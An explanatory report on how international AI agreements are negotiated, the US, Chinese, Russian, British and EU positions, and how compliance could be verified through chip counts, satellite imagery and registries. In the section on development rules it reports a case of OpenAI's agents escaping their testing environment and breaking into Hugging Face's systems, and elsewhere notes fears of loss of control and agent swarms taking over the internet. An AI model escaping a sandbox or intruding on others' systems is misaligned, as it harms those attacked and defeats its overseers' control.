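# Negotiating international AI treaties, and preserving drafts, when the major powers disagree

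## How an international agreement is made and where it can stop

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. On 21 November 2026 its member states gave themselves two more years to draft an international text on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

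International agreements on artificial intelligence go through the same stages as agreements on arms, trade or the environment. A group of states decides to negotiate, writes a text, adopts it, signs it and ratifies it, and the text later becomes law for the states that ratified it. The process can fail at any step, and what remains afterward depends largely on which step failed. States have adopted one binding convention on AI, through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, but in September 2026 it still lacked the ratifications it needs. They have also issued many non-binding declarations. No group of governments has opened treaty negotiations on limits for the most capable AI systems.

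### Binding and non-binding texts

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law". An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, so one has to read the text. Diplomats use "treaty", "convention", "agreement" and "protocol" inconsistently. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is binding if the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. States often choose "declaration" to signal that they did not intend this, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

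A non-binding text suits a government in a hurry because it needs no ratification, and it can still carry political weight. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a legal survey for the US Congress, gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made commitments on borders, human rights and confidence-building measures (steps, such as notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces). However, a government can drop such a text without breaking any law.

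States that agree on a goal but disagree on the details can first write a framework convention with the general aims, then add protocols with specific obligations, which each state accepts or declines separately. The standard example is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, followed in 1987 by the Montreal Protocol, which contained the actual controls on chemicals. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has the same structure. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026), and supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want to add one more.

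### From mandate to entry into force

Multilateral talks usually start from a mandate, the decision that tells a negotiating body what it may produce and by when. States fight over single verbs in it. The president of the Geneva conference told reporters that some delegations had objected to "negotiate" and the conference had settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A body that must negotiate a protocol has failed if it comes back without one, while a body that must develop an instrument and then recommend its legal form can come back with much less. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol for this reason. Where a forum works by consensus, any member can block the mandate. That leaves only what the experts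 have written so far, such as working papers, a report, and perhaps a list of possible elements. None of it has legal force, though another forum can pick it up.

During the negotiation, the chair usually keeps a working draft, called a rolling text, and revises it from session to session, with the disputed words in square brackets. When negotiations fail at this stage, the mandate usually runs out with words still in brackets, and states seldom reject the draft. The draft then remains a conference document that is not binding.

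Adoption fixes the content of the text, and the decision rule matters most at this stage. By default, the Vienna Convention requires all the states that took part in the drafting to agree. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text by objecting.

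About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Világgazdaság's *Megállapodtak a „gyilkos robotokról” szóló ENSZ-tárgyalások folytatásáról* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters. If at least 86 of those countries belong to the CCW, they would have made up two thirds of its 128 parties, enough to adopt a treaty at a conference that voted. The UN General Assembly does vote, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved one in which 163 states called for negotiations, by the Red Cross's count in A News.

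After an earlier failure in the same forum, Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) argued for leaving it, citing the treaties on antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, which came out of independent processes. States can adopt a treaty's text by vote, but the treaty binds only those that consent to it, so the powers that lose the vote can stay out. Requiring consensus lets those powers weaken or block the text, but gives some chance that they will join the treaty. Whether consensus is the better choice depends on how much the treaty would be worth without them.

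Once the negotiators have authenticated an adopted text, usually by signing or initialling it, no state can change it alone. The Council of Europe convention was adopted on 17 May 2024, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The 46 member states, the European Union and 11 non-member states had spent two years drafting it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty's clauses on consent, entry into force and the depositary (the office that keeps the text and collects ratifications) apply from the moment of adoption, so a treaty can lie unused for years and still have a working procedure for states to join.

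From signature onward, each state decides only for itself. Signing normally does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. If a state refuses to sign, the others can still join, and the same state can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

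Ratification is the act by which a signatory commits itself to a treaty. The gap between signature and ratification is meant to give governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A parliament can refuse approval, or a government can never ask for it. A state may also attach reservations, which exclude or alter particular provisions for itself, unless the treaty forbids them or they would contradict its purpose. If no signatory ratifies, the treaty creates little obligation beyond the signatories' interim duty not to defeat its purpose.

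A treaty enters into force when the conditions it sets are met. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Most multilateral treaties require a certain number of ratifications, and some require particular kinds of states to be among them. The Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) found in September 2026 that only the European Union had deposited one. A low number brings a treaty into force early, but perhaps without the states that matter most. If the treaty names those states and requires them all to ratify, each knows it won't be bound unless its rivals are too, but any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect for the rest.

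States that do not want to wait for a treaty to enter into force can agree to apply all or part of it provisionally. Unless they have agreed otherwise, any of them can end provisional application for itself by announcing that it will not join the treaty. The wait can be long. The Vienna Convention's 1986 companion treaty, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

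### Treaties and executive agreements in the United States

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present concur. When all 100 are present, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block any treaty. The two-thirds requirement has a precedent in the Continental Congress, where a treaty took effect only after nine of the thirteen states had approved it. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, delegates from small states wanted the Senate to decide because every state has an equal say there, and Alexander Hamilton defended the final clause by arguing that the president and Senate together offered more security than either alone.

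The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the U.S. process. The president submits the treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations can report it to the full chamber or do nothing. On the floor, senators can amend the text or attach reservations by simple majority, but the final resolution needs two thirds, so a majority can change a treaty that then fails. Approval permits the president to ratify the treaty, which the Senate does not do itself, but the president must accept the Senate's conditions. The other parties must also accept any amendment to the text.

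Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without a two-thirds Senate vote. Many, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, rest on an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress. Some rest on an earlier treaty, and others, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rest on the president's own constitutional powers.

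No court has laid down which subjects require a treaty, so it is unsettled whether a president could put limits on AI development into an executive agreement. Arms control agreements have traditionally gone to the Senate, and senators have declared that they will consider agreements limiting US armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. However, a 1961 statute accepts ordinary legislation as an alternative, and Congress used it in 1972 to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year stopgap on US and Soviet strategic offensive arms. The Senate would probably insist on a treaty for an AI agreement that looked like arms control. An agreement built around trade in chips would have better precedents for going through both houses.

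### Frontier AI and the few states that count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the models close behind them. Which systems qualify changes over time, but treaty drafters need a threshold that someone can check. They often propose one based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and very large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

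Few organisations can train such models, and nearly all are in the United States and China. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. American firms, especially Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Many of the largest AI data centres are also in the United States and China.

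Which states ratify matters more for a limit on frontier AI than for a ban on landmines. A state that joins a landmine ban gives up mines it might have laid, which does some good whoever else joins, but a state with no frontier developer, advanced chip industry or large data centres gives up nothing by joining a limit on frontier AI. A treaty ratified by every CCW party except the United States and China would leave frontier development roughly unchanged, while an agreement between those two and the handful of states in the chip supply chain would cover most of it. Outvoting the objectors, which worked tolerably for landmines, therefore looks like a poor option for frontier AI. A weakness of the narrow agreement is that it would have to take in new members as training a given level of capability gets cheaper and more states can do it.

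### Parking, abandonment and delay

Parking means keeping a draft or an adopted treaty available for later use while states whose consent it needs refuse to proceed. The US Senate's rules distinguish parking from abandonment. A bill lapses when a Congress ends, but a treaty on which the Foreign Relations Committee has not acted stays before the committee in the next Congress. Postponing a treaty indefinitely, which disposes of it permanently, requires a two-thirds vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 34 senators who could defeat a treaty could therefore also block its indefinite postponement. The Senate can also agree to send a treaty back to the president. The United States did not complete its ratification of the December 1948 Genocide Convention until November 1988. A maritime boundary agreement with Cuba went to the Senate in 1978 and has remained there. As of 2023,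 according to Mulligan, the executive branch was still applying it provisionally through a series of two-year executive agreements.

A single state can also abandon a treaty. If a signatory announces that it will not join, its interim duty ends, but the treaty remains open to other states.

Ordinary delay is harder to tell from parking, because outsiders see no progress in either case. In a delay, the states intend to go ahead and are waiting for a parliamentary vote or a legal review. Portfolio offers that explanation for the slow ratification of the Council of Europe convention. It also offers a more political one, that some governments may not yet want a conference of the parties to begin interpreting the convention and monitoring its implementation, which will happen once it is in force. To the extent that governments are holding back for the second reason, the case is closer to parking.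 A rough test is whether the missing state would proceed if its paperwork were finished tomorrow.

The main AI texts stood as follows in early December 2026, with the ratification count as of September.

| Text | Legal form | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Binding framework convention | Ratification: one of the five it needs |
| CCW text on autonomous weapons | Open | Drafting, under a mandate to 2028 |
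| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons | Non-binding | Approval in committee, October 2026 |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Non-binding | Adoption; nothing to ratify |
| Declarations of the AI summits since 2023 | Non-binding | Adoption; nothing to ratify |
| Treaty limits on frontier AI | Binding, in private drafts | No mandate |

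## What the major powers want an agreement to cover

A mandate for talks on frontier AI would have to specify the systems, activities and harms to be covered. The major powers disagree about most of these, and the United States opposes global rules of any kind.

### Who wants binding rules

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He was referring to "SI", or super intelligence, which is his administration's name for AI in general, so his objection was not limited to systems that surpass humans. In September he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "encourage" AI, "not rein it in", as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems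 grow more powerful* reported. The next day, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued to the Security Council that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so international bodies should help them share best practices and build capacity at home. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as ruling out "a global regulatory scheme".

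Trump has sounded softer about rules at home. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). On 8 November, days after the loss of both the House and the Senate, as described in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), he told an interviewer "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* adds his condition that regulation must not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He was talking about American law, so the remark does not contradict what he said in Shenzhen eleven days later. An agreement that bound China equally would meet his condition, taken literally. But he also said in the interview that China "has no guardrails", according to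 Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong about Chinese domestic law, which has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, though labels do not limit how capable a model becomes.

China wants international AI governance centred on the United Nations. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called in the Security Council for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal weight on "development and security". In UN usage, "development" means economic growth and access to technology, not the building of models. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A year earlier, while promoting a world AI organisation,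 he had called AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. None of these statements specifies a limit that China itself would accept. Just Security, comparing the American and Chinese action plans of July 2025, attributes China's multilateral language partly to its opposition to US export controls. If so, Beijing benefits from the language whether or not a treaty follows.

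China's position on slowing down is less clear. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. Beijing was therefore rejecting a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead, and its reply doesn't establish how it would respond to one that applied equally to both countries.

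Russia warns about an AI race and asks for access. According to TASS's *Russia's permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*, its deputy UN ambassador Dmitry Polyansky told the Security Council in September 2025 that an AI race could bring existential risks, as the arms race did. In November 2026 Russia won a vote on its own resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua wrote it with Russia, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December. The resolution is a set of non-binding principles, and Russia opposed a binding text on autonomous weapons, where one was a real prospect.

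Britain puts safety first but has asked for something looser than a treaty. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain was working towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Principles and standards can be binding but usually are not. French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot called for an international framework to regulate the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

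The European Union has done the most to bind itself. Its AI Act regulates companies that sell in its market, and the EU was the first to ratify the Council of Europe convention. But in June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that rests on a non-binding declaration, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). And Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, thought that the AI Act was losing support even among EU officials. The EU's record shows that it will accept binding law on AI, but not that it would push hard for a treaty that Washington opposes.

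Developing states are divided. Most of the 79 votes for Russia's resolution must have come from them, since the Western states that spoke opposed it. Yet Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in the same round as the EU. Participants in a Brookings discussion said many Pax Silica members want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. A government without its own frontier developer has a strong reason to stay on good terms with both suppliers.

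### Military systems

States usually exclude military use from general AI texts. Russia and its co-sponsors expressly excluded it from theirs. The Council of Europe convention does not apply to national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The EU's AI Act has similar exemptions. The exclusions make sense because a defence ministry that expects to lose freedom of action can stop its government from agreeing to a mandate. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks.

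The United States has been the most open about guarding its freedom to use AI militarily. According to Brookings, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so the administration is unlikely to accept such limits in a treaty. Xi says AI must always remain under human control and makes no exception for military use, but he has not attached any obligation to this principle.

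An agreement about how AI is used can exempt the military without losing much, since a rule on hiring software or medical devices need not apply to the armed forces. The exemption would do far more damage to an agreement about training. The same frontier model can write code, plan logistics and search for weaknesses in a power grid, and an army could use the exemption to train a model that no company was allowed to train. Each side would then suspect the other of moving its largest training runs to the defence ministry. Limits on frontier AI would probably have to cover military developers for the parties to have confidence in them.

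### Development or only use

Rules on development apply while a company is training or testing a model, and rules on use apply once someone puts the system to work. Miliband's requests concerned development, and were for rigorous testing of frontier models and "a system of assurance around model development". The EU's AI Act also covers developers, requiring those who make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

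Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government up to 30 days of access to models before release. According to Brookings, the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence and does not specify what the government should evaluate in that time. China regulates training data at home, but in its September speech and at Shenzhen it asked other states to cooperate on risks and did not propose common limits on training. The Council of Europe convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

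Bayer, a Hungarian scholar of media and international law, proposes controlling access to AI models through a central register of high-capability application programming interfaces (APIs), the software connections through which other programs reach a model. Providers would sign a contract with an international body, and those who broke it could lose their access keys. She prefers this to controls on computing power, data or code because people can create, copy or steal those, and because she expects bans to drive development underground. The proposal is weak against open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, because a user who runs one on private hardware needs no provider's API. Bayer notes that public models typically work through public APIs, but open-weight models are a large exception, since ABC News describes China as pursuing worldwide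 adoption of open-source models.

Some developers have asked for more than governments have. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A case described at the same meeting by Clément Delangue, co-founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, offers a practical argument for such a rule on development. OpenAI's agents had broken into his company's systems after escaping their testing environment. No customer was using the agents, so an agreement limited to use, meaning products in service, would not have applied.

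### Which harms count

Almost every government will condemn misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen. The other candidates divide them.

The Council of Europe convention centres on rights. Russia's resolution also contains rights language, covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, but Western states voted against it. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, attributed their opposition to the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopoly. He has an interest in that explanation, but it fits the American position on access. Bayer would leave human rights out of the text. She argues that states are unlikely to agree on terms that reflect values they do not all share, and that organisations which avoid discussing values, such as technical standards bodies, cooperate more successfully. The drawback is that an authoritarian government could use AI for mass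 surveillance and still comply fully.

The Chinese and American presidents have said nearly opposite things about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Xi asks that AI remain under human control. Trump said in September that robots and AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express. He was milder in Shenzhen, where he spoke of "bad elements" that need careful management. But his government has discussed with China a notification system for AI incidents serious enough to concern national security, so American officials seem to take the risk more seriously than the president's speeches suggest.

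The major powers disagree most about unequal access to AI, which Russia and China oppose and the United States wants to preserve. Russia and China treat the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries as a danger in itself. According to CNews, Fu said the opposing position would help "certain major powers" keep their superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports a related view from industry, where Delangue named the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest, as the biggest risk. Trump wants to keep that gap, and after his September summit with Xi he said "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. One treaty could cover misuse and loss of control without much trouble, but adding equal access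 would require the United States to give up an advantage it is working to extend.

### States or companies

Treaties bind states, which then regulate companies through national law. This would be the normal arrangement for AI too, and Miliband assumed it in his speech. He said governments cannot outsource the protection of their people to private companies and must be able to see what developers are doing. He also welcomed the companies' offer to provide that visibility, which therefore depends partly on their goodwill.

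The Council of Europe's negotiators could not agree on one rule for private firms. The convention covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations directly or take other measures that fit the treaty's purpose. This compromise helped get the text adopted, but it leaves the companies that build frontier models subject to whatever measures their home state chooses.

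The Trump administration has mostly preferred to let companies regulate themselves, which leaves little for a treaty to implement. Russia complains that a handful of companies already has too much power. Bayer proposes giving the companies seats in the organisation, with governments keeping a veto over basic ethical standards, because the largest firms control infrastructure that states find hard to regulate and because firms from rival countries often agree on technical standards faster than their governments do. Her proposal would also make lobbying more open. But it would give the firms a formal say over their own restrictions, and Altman himself told the Council that AI laboratories should not make the most important decisions alone.

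### All states or the few that build

China prefers to work through the UN, which gives every government a voice and sets the United States against a large majority. China has also signed up 29 countries for its proposed world AI organisation. The United States works with chosen partners through Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories, and talks to China directly. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, a middle course that would bring together the United States, China, Russia, the EU and the larger developing economies.

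Russia objects to discussing AI in the Security Council, even though it has a veto there. Its UN mission warned that the Western states on the Council would impose a self-serving approach at the expense of inclusive specialised forums, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Russia can veto a binding decision, but its veto doesn't stop other states from setting the agenda. A forum of all states suits Russia better, partly because it has no leading frontier developer and would probably be left out of an agreement among the states that build frontier models.

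Developing states also have an interest in a broad forum, but for a different reason. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) reports that Xi and other Asian leaders want AI fairly shared and regulated, partly to promote equitable growth. Two frontier powers negotiating alone would have no reason to put sharing on the agenda.

### What governments asked for in the 2026 consultations

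The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, after six months of consultations. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing, skills and institutions) first, according to the news site IT-Online. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue beyond July.

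The ranking is limited evidence because respondents chose to take part, and it doesn't show how far the second priority trailed the first. It also gives every government equal weight, so the many states with no frontier developers obscure the priorities of the two states that have most of them. But a treaty needs governments' consent, and the ranking suggests that a text covering only safety would offer most of them their second choice.

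An obvious bargain is to offer states help with AI technology in return for restraint. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar trade over frontier AI would be lopsided, because the United States and China would have to supply most of the technology and also accept most of the restraint. For now, the states that receive help can offer little in return except votes and, in some cases, minerals or sites for data centres.

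China could accept such a bargain more easily than the United States. It already offers other countries open models and training, and it would give up little of its position because American firms lead. The United States might accept a smaller version. Kratsios wants governments to build domestic expertise, and helping them set up testing institutes and incident response teams would build capacity and also support safety. Governments that ranked capacity first may find this a poor substitute for chips.

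### The case for a narrow agreement

Amodei asked the Security Council for "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China are both concerned about infrastructure hacking, bioweapons and out-of-control agents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Just Security found growing convergence between their 2025 action plans despite the hostile framing. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador in Washington, said in September that the need for cooperation was growing.

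The Security Council has also set two precedents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it created binding counter-terrorism duties for all states in resolution 1373. In 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Neither resolution needed ratification. The rivals on the Council could agree because the rules targeted people whom none of them wanted to arm.

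Bayer takes this logic further and would start with catastrophic risk alone, which she calls "level zero". She compares it to an alien invasion that might make governments set aside their feuds. She argues that because the danger seems remote, governments would expect to give up little by compromising, and that the organisation can add optional protocols later. That argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. By September 2026 Amodei was warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A nearer danger gives governments more reason to act, but any limits would now apply to models companies are already building.

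### Each side sees the other as the problem

The opposing case starts with the two governments' accusations against each other. According to ABC News, Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing has accused Washington of trying to build an AI monopoly. Trump said after the September summit, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". If he believes that, he would see a Chinese proposal for restraint as a way for China to catch up. Beijing similarly read Amodei's essay as containment presented as safety.

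Even terrorism has been hard to agree on. In September 2026 the Security Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, a much weaker measure than resolution 1540. Members had reportedly argued over which groups to name and what to say about new technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

But distrust damages some kinds of agreement more than others. If China broke a limit on training, it might pull ahead of the United States. If it failed to prosecute a group that misused AI, the United States would be somewhat less safe but would not lose its lead, and China would have its own reasons to stop such a group. Cheating on an agreement about misuse by non-state groups would therefore do much less harm, which helps explain why the two governments could agree on a channel for AI incidents in the same week that Trump ruled out "putting on brakes".

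The harder part of a misuse agreement is deciding what to require of developers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, so banning the use of AI to develop them would add little for those states. An agreement would add more if it required states to make developers test models for dangerous biological knowledge and withhold those that failed. That rule would conflict with open-weight release, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Chinese companies depend on open release to win users abroad, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that America needs more open-source models to compete with them. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Neither government currently has much incentive to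 limit what its companies publish.

A narrow agreement on warnings, criminal law and help after an incident therefore looks feasible, but one that restricts models looks much less so. Bayer hopes that a narrow agreement would grow into something broader, but a deal against terrorists would not show whether either power would accept a weaker position relative to the other. Participants in the Brookings discussion also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents with open-weight models and reporting systemic risks in finance.

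## How compliance could be checked, and why the powers disagree about it

A government that accepted limits on its most capable AI models would want to know whether its rivals were keeping to them. Nuclear inspectors use physical measurements, which trained experts can confirm independently, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nobody can measure how dangerous an AI model is in the same way. Most proposals for verifying compliance therefore start with AI chips. Inspectors can count them, and only a few companies make the advanced ones.

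### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. It assumes that companies and governments first declare their large clusters of AI chips and the work they run on them. The verifier then checks whether the declared work happened as described, whether the resulting models satisfy the treaty's rule, whether the declared data centres ran any large undeclared work, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A government that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so being strict about the other three doesn't help much.

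Undeclared sites are the hardest part of checking compliance, because inspecting one data centre can't prove that a state doesn't have another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a partial solution based on counting chips. The world has a finite number of chips, so the more of them a state can show are being used for permitted work, the fewer it has left for anything else.

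A cap on training compute is fairly easy to check, because the compute can be calculated from the model's design and the amount of training data. A rule that no model may help a novice build a biological weapon comes closer to what governments worry about, but checking it requires testing the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such tests as immature and cites the UK AI Security Institute's view that they can't certify a system as safe. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a rule they can check and one that addresses the danger.

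### One large training run

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one manages 40 percent of its maximum. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP per chip per year.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would therefore need about 8,000 chips running for a year. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the chips would draw roughly 11 megawatts, about as much as 9,000 American homes. A company could finish in three months with 32,000 chips drawing 45 megawatts.

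| Training run, spread over one year | H100 chips | Power | Visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 80,000 | 110 MW | A large industrial site with extensive cooling |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10^24 FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning |

### Satellites and electricity records

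According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The year-long run of 10^26 FLOP would draw almost exactly that much power. At the paper's lower figure of one kilowatt per chip, the same 8,000 chips would draw 8 megawatts, slightly below the threshold.

A large AI data centre can be identified by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. The cooling equipment needed for 1,000 chips is not unusual for the size of the building.

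The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in his sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centres. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

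Electricity records can similarly help identify data centres, which draw a high, steady load day and night. Most commercial buildings do not, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories do. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 megawatts.

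Satellite monitoring is available now, requires nobody's permission, and exposes only what a rival can already photograph. Electricity records require the cooperation of the inspected state and would also reveal how much power its other industries use. Neither method shows what the chips are computing. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, satellites would probably catch most ordinary violators, since avoiding detection would mean waiting a year for a model, which few developers would want to do. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, they would catch only developers who wanted a model very quickly.

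If better algorithms cut the compute needed for some dangerous capability by a factor of ten, the site needed for it shrinks from 11 megawatts to 1.1. Baker and colleagues conclude that a treaty based on compute probably can't keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely, but it can give governments time to prepare defences before the capability spreads.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries that pause frontier development. In the model, cooperation holds when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But the stock of compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement reaches the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9. The precision of that figure comes from the model's assumptions,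 but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a pause would need to limit new chips as well as training.

### Chip registries and the supply chain

A registry would record the owner and location of each AI chip from the factory onwards, and inspectors would check a random sample. This needs no new technology. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks in chip production, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. With the cooperation of those firms' governments, the registry could track almost every new chip. It would also need to cover factories inside China, which Beijing would have to open to foreign inspectors or close.

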